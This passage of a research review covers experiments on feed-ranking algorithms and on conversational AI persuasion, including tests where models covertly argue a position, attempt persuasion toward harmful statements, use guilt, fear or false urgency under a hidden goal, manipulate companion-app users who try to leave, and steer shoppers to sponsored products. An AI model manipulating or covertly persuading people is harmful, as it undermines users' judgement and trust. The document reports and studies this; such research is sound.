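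Meta's changes probably matter less for the attitude results, because participants answered the surveys on average about a month and a half into the experiment, only days after the drop began. But the public doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect, so nobody outside Meta can correct for them properly. Bagchi and colleagues note that platforms, unlike researchers, don't register their plans in advance.

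### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues used a setting that X already offered, so they didn't have to rely on the company. They recruited users through the polling firm YouGov and randomly assigned each one to use either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Participants earned $2.50 for staying on their assigned feed and completing the final survey, and 4,965 people did so.

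Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two experiments at once, switching the algorithm on for some people and off for others. The Meta study had tested only switching it off.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people initially on the chronological feed) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people initially on the algorithmic feed) |
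| --- | --- | --- |
| Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Calls the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | −7.4 points (−13.0 to −1.8) | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 (not significant) |

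Each column compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The first outcome measures how much a person prioritized issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Neither switch changed affective polarization or which party people identified with.

These are intention-to-treat effects. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time, and a browser extension that some of them installed recorded 89%. If compliance was 85% in both groups and the rest used the other feed, the 4.7-point effect would be about 6.7 points among compliers. Gauthier and colleagues describe their own estimates for compliers as very similar to the intention-to-treat ones.

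The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one, and a later audit with AI-run accounts found the same. It also contained more posts by political activists and far fewer from news organisations. The researchers propose that people who switched the algorithm on discovered conservative activists and followed them. If they later switch it off, they still follow those accounts, so the activists' posts keep appearing in their chronological feed and little changes.

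Consistent with this account, people who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists by the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was also 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds they would have seen at that point than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting. No such difference existed before the experiment.

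But this evidence comes from a small part of the sample. Only 556 of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. A gap of 3.7 points in a group that size is about ten people. The estimate for chronological feeds is based on even fewer people, because only 599 participants across both starting feeds combined ran the extension at the end.

The asymmetry is probably not an accident of the small group. The researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction, while switching it off moved it 0.017 in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that switched off was three times as large, and its interval runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.06, so a reversal of −0.12 would have been visible. The size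 of the effect of switching on is much less certain, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate.

The reason the two groups responded differently is less clear. Reweighting the sample to match the groups on age, education and other recorded traits didn't remove the asymmetry. People who choose a chronological feed may still differ in ways no survey captured, such as wanting more control over what they see. Most of them had probably also used the algorithmic feed before, since it was the default. If its effects last, they should already have been following some of the accounts it promotes. Seven weeks may also be too short for opinions to fade after the algorithm is turned off.

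The experiment randomized which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed, so it can't show that following activists caused the change in opinion. A stronger test would switch the algorithm on for everyone in a group of chronological users, then switch it off again and hide the newly followed accounts from a random half. If following activists caused the change, opinions should move back mainly in that half.

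The effect also seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome says that the algorithm promotes whatever content engages people, which in that setting happened to be more conservative. In another country, the same design might move opinion the other way.

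### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and abuse they see. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity and tried to leave the rest of the feed alone. They ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign.

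The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), describes the procedure:

1. Participants installed a browser extension and used X in the browser. For three days, it left their feeds as they were.
2. For the next seven days, it intercepted each batch of posts before it reached the screen.
3. A language model checked every political post for eight things, such as hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile. About a tenth of the average feed did.
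4. In one experiment, the extension pushed these posts far down the feed for a random half of 727 people. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added hostile posts that suited the person's politics.
5. The day after it ended, participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other side 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (−4.79 to −0.17). Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but together they are more convincing because two separate experiments moved people in opposite directions, as predicted. Participants are also unlikely to have just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

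The two effects were about the same size, even though the first group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls and the second saw only 23% more. The added posts may have had more influence because the extension chose ones that matched the reader's views, or the true effects may differ more than the estimates do. The study measured attitudes right after a week of treatment, so it can't show how long the change would last.

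### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X together. Its 9,386 participants kept the normal ranking or got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Two alternatives moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans, and a fourth replaced them with posts likely to appeal to both. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

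On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. People felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. All five estimates were reductions, and two were significant separately, those for adding news (0.044 standard deviations) and for promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042). The rankings had no significant effect on empathy, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, even when they added news to the feed.

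Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 in the earlier X experiment, but the two numbers are not quite comparable. The 2.1 covers only feelings about the other party, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between feelings about the two parties, which can also shrink because people feel less warmly towards their own.

The polarization result is fragile. The researchers registered ten primary outcomes, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005, but they report the p-value for this result only as below 0.05. However, they committed in advance to averaging across the five rankings, so they did not pick the comparison after seeing the data.

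Of the 16,823 people who completed the first survey, only 3,739 completed the last, though people were no more likely to leave one group than another. The analysis left out anyone who removed the extension within a week. The new rankings can't have driven these people away, because nobody's feed changed until at least 14 days after they signed up, so leaving them out isn't a serious flaw.

The measured effect was probably diluted because the extension couldn't change phone apps, and people could qualify with as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer. If someone did half their scrolling on a phone and the effect was proportional to exposure, changing the feed on both devices would double the effect.

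### Feeds that researchers built

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders write their own feeds, so William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues could test feeds there without altering a company's ranking. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the experiment, which *Nature* published. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, a chronological one, or a "diversified" one that reduced the influence of very frequent posters and of toxic posts.

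Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content the most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. For political posts alone, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase after the election. People with the engagement feed also came to overestimate how much others in their network disliked the opposing party.

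The feed also affected beliefs about whether toxic posts were acceptable, but the university's two accounts give opposite directions for the effect. In the first, Brady says people underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. In the second, from Kellogg Insight, people thought their network was less tolerant of such posts than it was. The Kellogg Insight version seems more likely to be right, because both accounts describe the result as a surprise and Brady had expected exposure to make extreme views look more accepted.

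*Nature* reviewed the plan for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* before the experiment began, and the peer-review file includes useful objections. One referee thought that measuring the outrage in each feed was closer to checking that the algorithms worked than to a finding about people. Another pointed out that the planned study could detect effects as small as 0.10 standard deviations, but earlier experiments with far larger samples had found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06. The final sample was somewhat bigger than planned, but each feed still had under 700 people, so finding no change in people's own hostility would be weak evidence that the feeds didn't affect it.

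Other researchers have built their own sites. Experiments on a YouTube-like site gave some viewers balanced recommendations and others slanted ones, and found no detectable short-term effect on attitudes. That result is evidence against the idea that autoplay quickly converts viewers, but one short session can't reproduce the effects of years of viewing. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, people whose purpose-built feed used engagement-based ranking formed more polarized and less accurate beliefs. Both designs let researchers control exactly what people see, but participants have no friends, habits or reputation on these sites.

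### Time spent and well-being

Platforms often argue that a calmer feed would drive users away. Four of the experiments measured both engagement and how people felt:

| Experiment | Use of the platform | Well-being and enjoyment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations with the algorithm on, and fell by 0.06 with it off (not significant) | No detectable effect |
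| Piccardi and colleagues | No significant change in time, reposts or likes | Fewer hostile posts reduced anger by 5 points out of 100 and sadness by 4 while people were scrolling, with no significant effect afterwards |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook −0.37 minutes a day, Reddit −0.20, X +0.32 | No effect on well-being, but slightly worse experiences on the platforms |
| Bluesky | No significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment with the diversified feed than with the engagement feed after the election |

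The rise on X in the third row is only 19 seconds a day, but it is still interesting because any change to a ranking that already maximized time should reduce the time people spend. However, the extension measured only browser use, so people may have shifted some of that time from their phones. Most of the worse experiences came from the rankings that added news or posts that defied stereotypes. These rankings replaced posts from accounts people had chosen with posts from strangers, which may have been less welcome.

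Small studies can also miss large changes in behaviour. In the X experiment that added hostile posts, people reposted 1.07% of what they saw, about twice the control group's 0.52%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A platform with millions of users could test within days whether the effect is real.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement between these studies disappears when their results are on the same scale. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found that polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, which is about the smallest effect the Meta experiments could detect. An effect of that size could have led one study to find an effect and the others to find none.

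The platforms also differ in how much political content they show. Political posts made up about 14% of what users saw on Facebook and 5% on Instagram in the Meta study, compared with roughly half the posts recorded in the 2023 X experiment. The definitions of "political" weren't identical, but the gap is large enough that reordering a feed would change the political content people see much more on X than on Facebook or Instagram.

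The results also depend on what the researchers changed. On X in 2024, reducing hostile posts and increasing them had effects of similar size, so the effects of a feed do not always persist after a switch back. This fits the idea that the algorithm's influence persists through the accounts people follow. The extension pushed down hostile posts even from accounts the reader followed, whereas a switch to the chronological feed leaves those accounts in place.

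In the 2023 X experiment, views on Ukraine and the investigations into Trump changed while affective polarization did not, so an audit that measured only polarization would have found no political effect. Opinions about a current event may be easier to change than feelings about a party, which people have often held for decades.

It is unclear how the length of a treatment changes its effect. A one-week treatment produced the largest shift in feelings about the other party and a six-month treatment produced a smaller one, so the effect may wear off. But the two studies also used different rankings on different platforms, and nobody has yet tested the same change for both a week and a year.

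### Effects on whole networks

All these experiments assigned feeds to individuals, whose friends went on seeing and posting what they would have anyway. If a platform changed everyone's feed, people might also post differently, which would change what others see.

Suppose a new ranking removes 20% of the hostility from what users see, and every 10% drop in the hostility they see makes them write 5% less of it. An experiment on a few thousand people will measure the 20% reduction. If the whole platform switches, people see less hostility and write less, which further reduces what everyone sees, until the total reduction settles at 33%. Even in an experiment, the control group can get some of the benefit because their friends in the treatment group post less abuse, and this makes the measured difference too small. In the Meta study, the control group's ranking affected the treatment group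 instead, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts that friends had found through ranked ones.

For this and other reasons, such as the short treatment, Cunningham argues that social media's total effect on polarization could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then become 0.3 to 0.6, a large share of the growth in affective polarization in the United States, which was about 1.1 standard deviations over four decades. But the multiplier is a rough guess, and he doubts that social media is the main cause, because polarization began rising long before social media existed and, between 1996 and 2012, grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online.

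Network effects may not always help. Chronological feeds reward frequent posting, so switching everyone to one could lead hostile authors to post more. Stray and colleagues expect their own rankings to do better if a whole platform used them, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt to them. In the Bluesky experiment, eight weeks of a different feed had no significant effect on what ordinary users posted or shared, which gives less support to the idea that they would adapt too.

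To measure these effects, a platform could assign feeds by community, such as a city or a cluster of people who mostly follow one another. The communities should have few ties between them, or the feed assigned to one will affect people in another. This design gives less precise estimates because people in the same community tend to behave alike. A million users in 50 cities may provide little more information than a few hundred independent people would. Only the platform can run such an experiment at full scale.

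## Measuring how far conversational AI persuades and manipulates

Researchers can experiment on a chatbot without a platform's permission. They can choose the model, write its instructions and randomly assign people to talk to it. But deciding what to measure is harder than with a feed, because a chatbot that changes someone's mind may have given them a good argument rather than manipulated them.

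Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, separate four ideas:

- *Persuasion* is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does.
- *Rational persuasion* does this with relevant facts and sound reasons, and leaves the person free to weigh them.
- *Manipulation* gets round or weakens the person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.
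- *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

Suppose a bank instructs its chatbot to sell a savings account. Quoting the real interest rate is rational persuasion. Telling a hesitant customer that a good parent would have signed up by now is manipulation, and inventing a higher rate is deception.

Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm even when it fails, because the attempt itself disregards the person's judgement. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

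An auditor has to find out whether a system can change minds, whether it tries to, and what methods it uses. One model might argue very well but refuse to promote violence, while another might try to make every user feel guilty without persuading any of them.

### A persuasion experiment from start to finish

The largest experiments so far come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which *Science* published. They tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The procedure was roughly this:

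1. A participant rates their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100.
2. Chance sends them either to a model with instructions to argue for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.
3. The participant rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.
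4. A month later, researchers ask some participants to rate it once more.
5. A language model with web search scores the accuracy of the factual claims in the conversations, and professional fact-checkers score a sample to check the model's work.

If the persuasion group ends at 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 points, close to the study's average of 9.4. Everyone could have moved a little, or a few people could have moved a lot, so a 9-point effect doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

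A chat was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training run | +1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.5 |
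| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply, with open Llama models | +2.3 |
| The same, with commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from how OpenAI adjusted the model after its main training. Training Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues helped much less, and the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

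The second model in the table is a reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Personalisation had a much smaller effect than public debate suggests. No method added more than a point, even when the model had information about the participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion. These experiments don't rule out larger effects from months of private conversations, which would reveal much more about a person.

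Conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its 95% interval was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99. Instructions to use evidence also change an argument's tone and structure, so the number of claims may not be the only cause.

The more persuasive set-ups were usually less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims passed the accuracy check. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, 62% passed when the model was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of the factors they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

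The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. The errors more likely arose because the models had to produce many claims quickly. An audit that measured only attitude change would miss these errors.

### Voters and conspiracy theories

In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested the method on candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 votes in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. A fourth experiment covered a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to a summary of the study, the conversations had three to five rounds and shifted preferences much more than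 political adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

Nature Asia (2025) points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. It also quotes a commentary in which Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that the models spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful. If a model has more information about one candidate than the other, the same instructions could produce a better-informed case for one side.

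Earlier work had used persuasion to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a language model durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Later trials have supported this. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review that found an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

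The size of a change in someone's views doesn't show whether the change was good for them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) therefore compares how people's views change after talking to a model with how participants' views changed in deliberative polls, where a cross-section of the public reads balanced material and then discusses an issue. A model that moved views in the opposite direction from the polls would warrant further investigation, though its arguments might still be better.

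Flattery is another possible means of persuasion, and GPT-4o's sycophantic update in 2025 made it urgent to test. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about feminism. Sycophancy was not associated with any change in opinion, although it affected how people experienced the conversation. But nearly every conversation contained some sycophancy, so the study had few conversations without it for comparison.

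### Chatbots against paid human persuaders

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), an early comparison, tested interactive chatbot conversations against 30- to 60-second videos of a human advocate. The design favoured the chatbots because they had more time and could answer objections.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders under fairer conditions. The human persuaders typed to participants on the same platform as the AI, and most groups of them competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

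| Human persuaders | Their effect on attitudes | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which was not statistically significant, and still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

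The AI lost its lead when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its messages. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. With messages of about 55 words and a delay of about 92 seconds, it tied with the coached debaters (95% interval for the difference −1.7 to +1.6 points). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This is strong evidence that the volume of material matters, though the test changed speed and length together and can't separate their effects.

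The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore can't rely on users to report a persuasive chatbot's errors.

In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence. So the AI's advantage extends beyond survey answers, but giving away a bonus they have just received is easier for people than setting up a monthly payment.

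Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. Among the 2,782 people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

Even this comparison covers only text between strangers. Canvassers usually talk to people face to face, where typing quickly is no advantage, and people may find a friend's message more persuasive than a stranger's facts.

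### When people have to choose to listen

All these participants had agreed to a conversation and received money for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot to find out what happens when people use one for ordinary tasks. After a four-week introduction, they randomly divided 3,160 American voters into three groups for eight weeks:

- One group had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.
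- A control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- A third group also used the normal chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (the 95% interval just touches zero), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

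The covert chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had added an economics story and some suggested questions about money to everyone's home page to create more. It raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in its group never saw it come up.

The rarity of the intended argument only partly explains why the covert conversations had a smaller effect. Being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving that argument by 51 percentage points. Using the formula for compliers from the section on feed experiments, we divide the group's average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 and get an effect of about 0.07 on the people the argument reached, which is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing mention is also a weaker argument. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared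 with 212 in the open one.

Timing may have exaggerated the contrast, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those the argument reached was 0.14, which is double the overall figure but well below 0.36. These people may also differ from the rest.

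Covert persuasion also had a drawback for the chatbot's provider, because people in that group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders can look for such a campaign because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. An auditor could send the same questions every week and check whether the replies begin to favour one side.

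The experiment tested only one restrained set of instructions on one fairly obscure policy. A company could train the model to persuade, or slant its sources across many topics. Few people ask chatbots about politics now, but more may start. In one week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

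Warning people before the conversation also seems to help protect them from persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) randomly showed some people a general warning about AI persuasion before they talked to a model that tried to change their views. Laboratory studies that tell participants what to expect may therefore understate the effect on unwarned people, while overstating how many people would listen.

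### Whether models attempt to persuade

Testing whether a chatbot can talk real people into terrorism would be unethical, so *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures *propensity*, meaning how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it would succeed.

In the test, one model is told to persuade a user of a statement. A second model plays the user, who strongly disagrees, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. The 600 statements range from harmless facts to calls for murder and torture.

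Every model argued for the harmless statements. On the most harmful ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade most of the time, and Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in around 30% of cases. o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet nearly always refused. These are 2025 models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

The most useful result is that GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 of 100 harmful cases but refused every direct request for help with the same acts. A safety test that only asked for help would have missed these attempts. Further training designed to remove the safeguards raised the rate of attempts to between 93% and 100%, depending on the type of harm.

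The test measures whether a model follows an instruction to persuade, not whether it would start persuading people unprompted. Akbulut and colleagues came a little closer to testing this by giving Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

The eight tactics counted included appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies with the first set of instructions and in 8.8% with the second, which gave the model a side to argue for but didn't ask it to use manipulative tactics.

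More manipulation didn't reliably bring more success. In conversations about public policy, the two versions changed beliefs and behaviour about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while attacks on other groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The study covered 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Its comparison group read one-sided information cards, so the results show how much more a conversation influences people than one-sided reading does. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective on investment and least effective on health, where one version strengthened people's existing preferences less than the cards did. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. Passing a test on political topics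 in one country is therefore weak evidence about a model's financial advice in another.

### Companion apps that won't say goodbye

Some apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many of them earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and classified the replies by hand.

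They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. They found no manipulative replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, so a companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

An auditor can't tell from the replies alone whether anyone at these companies planned them. Users create many Character.ai personalities, and a model that imitates a clingy character may produce clingy goodbyes without any instruction to keep users in the chat. To tell a business decision from a side effect, the auditor would need the instructions and training records.

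An experiment then measured whether such replies work. After 15 minutes with a chatbot, 1,161 adults said goodbye and received one of six replies:

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
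| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, helped explain the extra engagement. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. An audit based on session length alone would count this engagement as a success for the app. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so the tactics may not benefit the company in the long run.

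### Adverts inside answers

A chatbot that recommends products can favour a sponsor in its choice of words, which is harder to spot than a banner ad. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored", so these books were no better than the others on average. People choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

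| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

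The last column shows what share of the books a participant named were actually sponsored, averaged over all participants. People who noticed no bias count as zero.

The chatbot's words had far more influence than the books' position. Labels and a warning lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a tiny increase, so labels may help somewhat, but they didn't cancel the effect.

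When offered a dollar in cash instead, buyers were about as likely to keep a book they had been talked into as one they had found by searching. About 5% of people in the three persuasion groups switched to the cash after learning about the promotion. The harm is small for a cheap e-book and could be greater for a loan or a medicine, but this experiment can't show whether people would be as easy to steer with those products.

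Ad labels affect AI agents differently from people. According to *Ads for Agents* (2026), earlier studies found that AI agents are less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), people thought less of a chatbot when its answers included a sponsorship link, so companies have a reason to prefer vague labels.

Users may be able to avoid sponsored recommendations with a simple request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up a study in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when their instructions gently encouraged it. The most effective user request it tested cut sponsored recommendations 47-fold in ten open-source models and to zero in two OpenAI models. However, few users will think to make this request unless they suspect an advert.

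These experiments show what a company could do rather than current practice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarises companies' stated policies on advertising. OpenAI says the adverts in ChatGPT appear below the answer, carry labels and don't influence what the model writes. Anthropic says Claude will have no adverts or paid product placements. Meta says it may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise adverts elsewhere.

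An outsider could test OpenAI's promise by asking the same shopping questions many times from accounts with and without adverts, then counting the brands in the answers. The accounts would have to use the same model, because free and paying users may get different ones.

### Simulated users and automated judges

Many of these tests used a language model in place of a person because it is cheaper and avoids harming anyone. But a simulated user may behave differently from a real one and so get different replies. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated participants than with real people, so an audit that relied on the simulation would have overstated the rate. The companion-app figures similarly depend on how GPT-4o behaved as the simulated user, and a companion may respond very differently when a real user who has talked to it for a year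 says goodbye.

A simulated user is even less suited to measuring whether persuasion succeeds. It can report that its belief has risen from 10 to 60, but it cannot vote or lose money. Kowal and colleagues therefore left belief change out of their results.

Automated judges need checking too. In Kowal and colleagues' test, the judge agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 84% of messages, but on only 77% for the most harmful topics, where mistakes matter most. For the same GPT-4o conversations on those topics, the measured rate of persuasion attempts ranged from 56% to 65% depending on the judge. The judge was also very poor at grading persuasion on a 100-point scale, so the researchers asked it only for a yes or no.

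When a tactic is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, as they can with rare violations in a feed. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against 5,401 human annotations, all on public policy, and sensibly reported manipulation rates only for that subject. Before using a judge on conversations about health or romance, an auditor should have people label a new sample.

### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic test for

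The companies disagree about whether to test for persuasion risks before releasing a model. OpenAI used to rate each new model's persuasive ability but dropped the category in April 2025. Recent models had reached "medium" risk by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on new capabilities that could cause severe harm. The company said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

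OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans political adverts and the use of the company's products to produce campaign messages at scale, but lets campaigns use them for planning, translation and everyday writing.

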